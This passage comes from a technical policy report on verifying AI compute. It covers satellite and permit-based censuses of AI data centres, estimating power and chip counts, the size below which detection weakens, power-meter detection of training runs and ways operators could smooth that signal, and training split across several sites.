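Access to the data would also be a problem, especially in the United States. The European Commission holds the energy database and also supervises the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act, but confidentiality rules may prevent its AI staff from using the data. The EIA would collect companies' answers under a 2018 law that restricts their use to statistics, so a regulator generally couldn't use them against the company that gave them. Congress could change that, but companies might then answer less candidly, which would make the energy statistics less accurate. A separate reporting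 duty for large AI clusters, with its own form and regulator, would avoid this conflict.

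## Epoch AI's census of data centres from satellite images and permits

The EU keeps energy reports on individual data centres confidential, and the proposed American survey would publish only totals, so researchers outside government need other ways to find clusters. Epoch AI has compiled a public census of large AI data centres from news reports, local permits and satellite images. Epoch AI reported that in late November 2026 the census covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. A foreign government could use the same images, though it might have no permits to check them against.

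### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually first learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, a New York Times story alerted its researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and found a group of large buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

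The cooling equipment, generators and substation that identify an AI data centre have recognisable shapes. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand around the building or on its roof. Generators are plain boxes in a row along the building's side, sometimes with exhaust stacks. An American substation looks like a grey slab covered in electrical gear, while a Chinese one is often inside a building with cables coming out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by an analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's census, a building of the right size with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

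Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count fans, Epoch AI needs pixels of 30 cm or less and usually has to buy the images. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A large government could afford that but a research group could not, so Epoch AI depends on news reports and documents to know where to look.

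Permits supply details that images lack. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, even if it takes all its power from the grid. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to cover a site's peak demand, so the total capacity is a rough guide to the site's power, although Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

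Satellite images and permits both go out of date. Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), an academic study that checked a vendor's list of addresses against aerial images, also found that some new buildings did not yet appear in the images, and that an address could belong to a different building on the same campus.

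### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI counts cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told 404 Media for its article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants to know a site's power first, because it can work out the computing capacity and cost from that.

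The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that they could predict a unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. They then use two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies as well as computers. Epoch AI normally converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), a factor of 1.2 or 1.4.

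Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a test of Epoch AI's cooling model because a draft state permit gives the capacity of the site's cooling towers. Epoch AI counted seven towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and reports that its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The draft permit, from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025), gives a maximum flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's convention, every three gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow can remove about 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's figure.

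However, the permit's total is for 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings. The 210.5 MW almost certainly covers both buildings too, although Epoch AI's description mentions only one. If so, each of the 28 fans would account for about 7.5 MW.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, or 158 MW for both. Dividing 210.5 by 158 gives a cooling overhead of about 1.33. At Google's usual PUE of 1.2, the two buildings would have a facility power of about 190 MW, which is less than their cooling capacity. Google may have installed more cooling than it needs, or Epoch AI may use a higher PUE for this site.

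### From megawatts to chips

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can calculate the IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers network switches and other equipment outside the servers. For 100,000 H100s in servers that draw 1.3 kW per chip, the formula gives 148 MW. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies rarely publish their chip counts.

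The researchers usually have to estimate the number of chips from the site's power. They guess the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, using separate estimates of which companies bought which chips and assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. They then divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, they assume this total is 1.74 times the power of the chip alone. Finally, they convert the number and type of chips into H100-equivalents.

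The type of chip makes an enormous difference. Epoch AI expects Omaha to have five buildings by 2028, each with 79 MW of IT power:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 0.3 |
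| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 0.2 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of Building 1 with the same power. Someone who counted every fan correctly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore misjudge the computing capacity several-fold. Google could also replace the chips in an old building without changing anything outside.

### How accurate the estimates are

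Judging by the specifications, a unit's real cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

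That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference data. Its broader finding that about 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 is a safer guide to a new site, so a site estimated at 100 MW most likely has between 71 and 140 MW.

The model's estimates can be badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later corrected the type of cooling. A similar mistake that produced a believable number would be much harder to notice.

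Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside to count. For this design, which can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, the researchers have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts. They expect the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

The best protection against these errors is to compare several sources. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six, including the substations, the cooling equipment and the developer's statements. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It also publishes its corrections. *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 184 to 170 MW and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

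According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that chip numbers, chip types and power use are hard to extract from satellite images. Epoch AI's later results suggest they were too pessimistic about power capacity. They were right about chips, which Epoch AI mostly infers from sales and ownership.

### Checking what companies claim

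Analysts can also use satellite images to check companies' public statements. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and images from that month confirmed it. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

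Aerial photographs had a more direct effect at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. The local utility had published the capacity of one of the site's substations, about 150 MW, so an analyst could guess that another of similar size had the same capacity. The utility later confirmed this.

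It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. At Omaha, Epoch AI assumed that the first building opened six months after its roof was complete. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* gives better evidence for two buildings at a Meta site. Cars were parked at the entrances, and satellite images showed coloured smears on many of the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning. Such signs show that a building is running but give little indication of how heavily its chips are being used.

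### What the census leaves out

When Epoch AI launched the census in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. These sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers worldwide, which Epoch AI put at about 15%. By September 16, 2026, the census covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI computing, according to Epoch AI. On December 3, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

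The missing share could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The gap shrinks slowly because companies keep installing chips, so Epoch AI has to add sites just to maintain its coverage.

Most of the computing missing from Epoch AI's census is probably not secret. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and adds planned sites only after construction has begun. It acknowledges that data centres below 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing. The census could therefore omit a university cluster, an older Google building or a few rented halls, even though their owners have never hidden them.

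Records of chip ownership support this explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. This share is of chips, not H100-equivalents, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46%. But it suggests that much of the computing outside the census belongs to well-known companies whose buildings nobody has yet added to it.

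Epoch AI's census is much less complete outside the United States. Only three of its 86 sites in September were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it lists at Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu have at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents combined, while China's official total is more than two million. The country's other clusters are mostly in zones that officials advertise, so the gap is due more to Epoch AI's limited access to documents than to secrecy.

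An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a site's absence from the census as suspicious in itself. A national regulator that compared the census with a complete energy register would probably find many ordinary data centres that Epoch AI had never looked for. A site missing from both lists would deserve much more attention.

### The size below which detection weakens

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum size for reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. This limit depends on how unusual a site's cooling equipment looks. A cluster of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller clusters are harder to spot because they can use the same chillers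 and air conditioners as ordinary buildings.

The main test of this limit is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The real limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four sites are also too few to show how often a better classifier, or an experienced analyst, would miss sites this small.

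Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could reliably find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because many of the buildings look generic. It considers automated searches mostly a future possibility. Clymer's results are more encouraging, but someone searching a whole country would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes factories, hospitals and shopping centres for data centres, because even a low error rate could produce thousands of false alarms.

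The computing capacity that fits below the limit is also growing. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the fifth building in Omaha, it would support about 50,000. In 2028, a cluster with the same capacity as one that satellites could easily find today might be small enough to escape notice.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide, and deliberate concealment would make detection less reliable at any size.

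### Heat and exhaust

Ordinary satellite images show what a company has built, while thermal images can show which parts are in use. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with pixels 3.5 metres wide, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Some chillers and transformers were warm and others were not, so an analyst could tell which parts of the site were active.

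SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the company can detect when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. This is marketing, and the Rockdale image is weak support for it. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that SatVu did not disclose which facility the image shows. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare the heat with the mine's electricity use. A bitcoin mine also gives off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster. The Federation of American Scientists nevertheless considers thermal imaging a promising subject for research, and notes that SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026.

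*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured the exhaust from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. The team used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution across the United States from space every hour. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 km, far too large to show a building. The team rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived. They then corrected their results using seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys.

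They first detected the turbines' exhaust in December 2025, at about 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 kg an hour, about 19 times the rate they calculated from the site's permit. The permit was for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls, but SpaceXAI was still relying on temporary ones. In late July, only 14 of the 69 turbines on the site had pollution controls. Emissions grew more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests the company wasn't running all of them at first.

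An overseer can use this method to check on a self-powered site that has few grid records, but only if the turbines are dirty. If SpaceXAI had kept its emissions to the permitted level, Gauld and colleagues would have detected nothing. The method is also better at confirming that a site is running than at finding one, since the exhaust from any other gas plant would look the same.

### Dividing a gigawatt among smaller sites

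If a company built ten data centres with 100 MW of IT power each instead of a single one-gigawatt site, each would still be ten times the size at which satellite detection weakens. With Omaha's design, each would need about nine large cooling towers, as well as generators and a substation. In the United States, each would normally also need its own air-quality permit.

Ten 100 MW sites would be harder to find than one gigawatt site only because fewer people would be looking for them. A gigawatt project makes national news, while a 100 MW project may appear only in a local newspaper or a planning notice. Epoch AI would also give the smaller project a lower priority.

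An estimate of the total capacity of ten sites might be more accurate than an estimate for one large site, because overestimates at some sites would partly offset underestimates at others. The errors wouldn't offset each other if all ten sites used the same unfamiliar cooling system or unknown chip, because the researchers would repeat the same mistake at each one.

Establishing that the sites belonged to the same company would be much harder. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy proposed to issue the Omaha operating permit to Westwood Solutions LLC, a name that doesn't mention Google. Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. A company with ten sites could use a different name for each. Researchers can sometimes recognise a company by the design of its buildings, as Epoch AI did with Amazon in Mississippi, but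 this doesn't work if the company rents space in somebody else's data centre.

It may be unclear who uses a data centre even when its owner is known. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips in Omaha but lists the company's AI research division, Google DeepMind, only as a speculative user. Cloud companies often keep their agreements with AI developers secret. The images also would not show whether the ten sites were training one model together or working separately.

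## Recognising a training run from a power meter

Training a model makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. An electricity meter that takes several readings a second may therefore be able to show whether a cluster is training, which satellite images can't. An inspector could clamp the meter around a supply cable outside the computers and seal it against tampering, so the method would not depend on the operator's records or on security features inside the chips.

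### Where the rhythm comes from

In a large training run, all the chips alternate in sync between computing and exchanging results. Computing takes a lot of power and the exchange takes much less. The next step starts once the slowest chip has finished.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) estimates from published measurements that a large run repeats this cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. For a run that draws 130 MW, that is a drop of nearly 40 MW about once a second. A single chip's power can drop further, by 80% within milliseconds for an H100, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that would smooth the swings.

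In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings. They observed that when a single training job occupies most of the chips, the chips' swings in power draw add up to a large swing for the entire data centre.

Servers running inference don't follow a shared cycle as they do in training. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the servers keep adding new ones to the batch they are working on and removing finished ones. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, put the power swings from training at tens of megawatts, with a frequency of 0.05 to 1 cycle a second. They expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step.

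Recordings from real chips mostly support this contrast. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs about ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, produced regular steps, with an extra dip each time the computers saved a copy of the model. During inference, the pattern depended most on how the requests arrived. When the server always kept the same number of requests running, many started and finished together, and the power draw also became regular, repeating with each new group.

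Grid engineers study these swings because they can disturb the power system. A grid has natural frequencies, some of them close to one cycle a second, and a load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation. Ko and Zhu simulated seven one-gigawatt data centres on a simplified model of the grid in western North America, and the grid's frequency swung by up to about 0.2 Hz. Putting the same load into three larger sites made the oscillations worse, but spreading the sites across the grid could also make them worse.

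### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter at the edge of a data centre could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one, using Ko and Zhu's model for the training. One large training run accounted for 90% of the peak power of the AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. For comparison, they also simulated the facility with inference in place of the large run.

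A training run's power draw doesn't rise and fall at a perfectly steady rate. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A standard test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the rate was steady, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

The team therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later adopted in the search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

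1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power draw fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Divide each strength by the median strength in the same frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, shows how far a frequency stands out from the rest.
4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible total contrast, after subtracting a penalty for every change of frequency.

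The score of the best path is:

V = max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ] ÷ N

Here kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, numbered from 1 to 23, and L(kⱼ, j) is its contrast. N is the number of frames, and λ is the penalty for moving to the next frequency up or down, which the team set to 1. A rhythm about 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of 3. If it stays that strong in all 36 frames and drifts by ten steps in total over the five minutes, its score is (36 × 3 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 2.7.

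The penalty for jumping between frequencies separates training from inference. A training run produces one strong frequency that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. The simulated inference fluctuated even more than training within the search range, but across many frequencies. A path through them either jumps often, and is penalised, or has weak contrast. In one inference recording that the team shows, the best path scored 0.73.

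The team set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, so that only 1% of five-minute windows without the large run would set it off. At that threshold, the tracker detected every run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs at 1.5, the largest drift tested. An idealised test given the exact statistics of windows with and without the large run detected every run at every level of drift, so the few misses were due to the tracker, not a lack of signal.

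With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a facility without a large run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. To judge a longer period, the team combined the evidence from successive windows. Each window gets a p-value (p), roughly the share of 5,000 windows without a large run that scored at least as high. The test converts this into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p), multiplies the factors together, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, while one that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough for an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, this test gave three false alarms.

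When the simulated operators tried to hide their training, the tracker still caught most runs within a day, and hiding made training more expensive.

### How fast the meter must be

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second.

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a rhythm at its true frequency, so two readings a second are enough for rhythms of up to one cycle a second. Faster rhythms still appear in the data, but at the wrong frequency. For example, a rhythm of 1.4 cycles a second looks like one of 0.6, where the tracker can still find it. At one reading a second, this effect moved most training rhythms below the range the tracker searches, and detection fell to 33%. Some meters filter out fast fluctuations before taking a reading, which would remove the faster rhythms. A meter with a sharp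 filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

The limit on averaging has a different cause. If the power draw cycles once a second and each reading is an average over one second, every reading covers one complete cycle and they all come out the same. The share of the swing that survives averaging is:

sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)

where f is the rhythm in cycles a second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At one cycle a second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing, while a one-second average keeps none of it. Detection was 94% with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages, even at 20 readings a second.

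The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter must also let the rhythm through. In simulations where this equipment removed at least 90% of the power swing at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

These requirements are modest for a scientific instrument, but many meters already in data centres would not meet them. In Meta's cluster, the power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and the monitoring system collects them only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues considered using this data to respond to power swings and found it too slow. An ordinary billing meter is far slower, typically recording one total every 15 minutes to an hour. A training run goes through roughly 900 cycles in 15 minutes, so the total cannot show their rhythm, though it can help to rule out a large run.

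| Meter | Readings | Averaging time | Fast enough for the tracker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the simulations | 2 a second | Up to 0.5 seconds | Yes |
| Meta's rack power supplies | One every few seconds | 1 second | No |
| Typical billing meter | One every 15–60 minutes | The whole interval | No |

Grid companies may install faster meters for their own reasons. In May 2026 a working group at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a guideline on large electricity users. It recommends that transmission line owners use high-speed devices that can detect oscillations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). A device that can record a grid oscillation of one cycle a second could probably also record a training run. If the grid company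 shared its readings, a home government might then get suitable data without installing anything. However, the guideline is voluntary (Texas RE, *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*).

### Evidence from real chips

The 96% detection rate comes entirely from simulation. The training half of the simulation has reasonable support, because Ko and Zhu took its parameters from published measurements. They couldn't compare the result with AI companies' proprietary data, but researchers from Amazon Web Services and Meta told them it matched their experience.

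The inference half is weaker because Kimpson, Baker and Graham built it from descriptions of how inference servers schedule their work, chose the size of the fluctuations themselves, and did not check the result against measured power. If real inference is more regular than their model, the tracker will give more false alarms. They plan to test the method on a real cluster with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. Wang and colleagues' recordings could help to check the model, but they cover only a few GPUs at a time. That team lists measurements of whole facilities as future work.

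The closest experiments on real hardware measured one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which a facility meter taking ten readings a second could not resolve.

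*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that records the current of an H200 while it does the work its operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. The detector is not taught what training looks like. In one day of test recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

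The method relies on a complete and accurate set of recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the set, the monitor gave an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that at once, but some other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without warning.

Both methods need a probe at the chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to fit a probe to every chip or check a random sample. Measuring the whole facility's power requires only a meter on each main supply line, which is much easier to negotiate and maintain. A power meter also records no code, training data or model parameters, so an operator has less reason to refuse it than a device that copies network traffic.

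### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a repeating pattern of power use, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested three more elaborate classifiers on simulated loads that were not training, including a non-AI program that ran in a loop, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. All three classifiers labelled each of these loads as training in at least 97% of the recordings.

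Some of these patterns will occur in honest data centres. When a company runs a model over a large batch of stored documents, there are no irregular user requests to break up the rhythm. Chips also have power-management circuits that run in cycles. On one Nvidia A100, the team measured a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, within the range the tracker searches.

The power-management cycle should matter less in a large cluster. The circuits on different chips don't work in step, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the training swing would be 10,000 times as large as on one chip, and the power-management swing only about 100 times as large.

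The team suggests that inspectors keep a list of the other known repeating loads at each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for repeating signals from their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the site. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to question the operator or send an inspector, not as proof of a violation.

The tracker can't measure the size of a run, so if a rule allows fine-tuning or training below a compute threshold, permitted work could set off the same alarm as a forbidden run. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the number of chips and the site's total energy use, to tell whether a run was above the threshold. The tracker also detects only training in which the chips work in step, at a rhythm within the range it searches.

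### Equipment that smooths the signal

A more serious problem is that the signal is bad for the grid. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert with seven actions to reduce the risks from large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that NERC had observed sudden drops in demand and significant oscillations that developed within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond.

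Operators have several ways to smooth their power draw:

- **Energy storage at the grid connection.** You, Lou and Yang (2026), in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, simulated a battery for the slower swings and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but responds faster, for the rest. Together they cut the disturbance to the speed of the grid's generators by more than 80%.
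- **Energy storage in the racks.** *EasyRider*'s power supply spreads a change that takes milliseconds over 30 seconds or more.
- **Software and firmware.** *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an Nvidia "power burner" mode that keeps a chip's power from falling too quickly when a job ends. Meta's cluster runs extra calculations whenever the chips would otherwise be waiting. According to Ardestani and colleagues, this removed the pulses from training completely and slowed the main job by less than 3%.

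According to You and colleagues, NERC's guidance recommends such measures and suggests that grid companies could set limits on oscillations as a condition of connection. If they do, an honest operator could remove the rhythm from its power draw just by following the rules. The October study did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load.

It responds that inspectors can put a second meter between the storage and the chips, where the power draw still swings. They could also meter the battery itself. To keep the site's total steady, the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training run, so its own power flow shows the same rhythm. If the battery serves a whole building or a row of racks, either meter can sit outside the computers. If the storage is inside each rack, the meters have to go there too, and inspectors would need many more of them.

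The second meter does not help against software smoothing, because the chips themselves draw steadier power and even a meter inside the rack would record the smoothed load. Meta's results show that the large pulses disappeared, but not whether a sensitive tracker could still find a faint rhythm. Inspectors at a site that uses this smoothing might have to rely on probes at the chips or on other evidence.

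The position of the meter often matters at sites that generate their own power. At Colossus 2, the batteries that smooth the supply could hide the rhythm from a meter at the gas turbines or on the grid connection. The meter would have to be between the batteries and the computers to detect it.

### Several sites

The detection studies each covered a single facility or a single chip, so any conclusion drawn from them about a country with many sites is an inference.

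Once a meter is in place, a training run should be no harder to recognise at a small site than at a large one, because detection depends mainly on how much of the site's power goes to the run. If a developer divided a run among 20 small sites, the power draw of each would still rise and fall with the training. But inspectors would have to find all 20 sites and install, seal and maintain a trusted meter at each.

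A single meter further up the grid would be a poor substitute for one at each site. Krajacic and colleagues simulated two data centres in the same area whose power swung at the same frequency. The nearby voltage swing was about twice that from one site when the two were in step, but only about 3% of it when they were half a cycle apart. A grid company that measured only the combined load of a district, such as the crowded industrial zone in Ulanqab, could therefore record very little fluctuation while several data centres there were training models.

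More sites also mean more false alarms. At three a day per site, 20 sites would produce about 60 a day. The test that combines a day's evidence would produce roughly one or two a day across 1,000 innocent sites, if real facilities behave like the simulated ones.

Even a correct alarm at every site would not show that the sites were working together. Twenty alarms could come from 20 separate training runs or from 20 parts of one run, and the October study did not test whether meter readings can be used to distinguish the two cases. Two unrelated runs could have the same rhythm by chance. A rhythm that changed at several sites at once would be better evidence. If all the sites have to wait for the slowest chip before each new step, a fault at one site should slow the others at the same moment. Pauses to save the model might also coincide. To check this, inspectors would need meters with closely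 matched clocks and the right to compare data from different operators' buildings.

Comparing the sites' meter readings would be much less useful if the sites exchanged results only occasionally. Between exchanges, power use could rise and fall at different times at each site, so the readings would have little in common.

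## Training one model across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several of its own data centres. Google and OpenAI have trained models this way, and Microsoft has built a dedicated network for it. Splitting a run can affect which laws cover it, because some laws count all the computing that goes into a model and others count the chips at one location.

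### A copy of the model at each site

The usual method is data parallelism, which developers also use inside a single cluster. Each site has a copy of the model. The developer splits each batch of training data among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, so that they all finish at about the same time. Each site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter. The sites combine their gradients and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

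The sites need long-distance links only to exchange gradients. Distance adds little delay within one country, because a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because a gradient contains a number for every parameter and the largest models have trillions. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry a gradient in under a second only for a model with up to 560 million parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Companies therefore connect their sites with dedicated fibre.

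### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what a training run with 10 GW of facility power would require. Its researchers picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre near each one. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the data centres. These plants probably couldn't spare that much power, but the researchers expect companies could find similar amounts nearby.

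Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as the largest training run at the time, xAI's Grok 4. The hypothetical model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time between exchanges depends on the size of each batch. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but above a "critical batch size" extra data in a batch adds little. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research and got a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens:

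2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million batches

100 days ÷ 1.8 million batches ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch

The exchange has two parts, the travel time around the ring and the time to send the data. Each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, and neighbouring sites have links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second:

4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

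Together these come to a little under a quarter of a second, or less than 5% of the time spent on a batch. The exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and fewer if the sites began sending results before they finished computing.

A link of 6 petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, which would be about $90 billion, plus another $150 billion for the racks.

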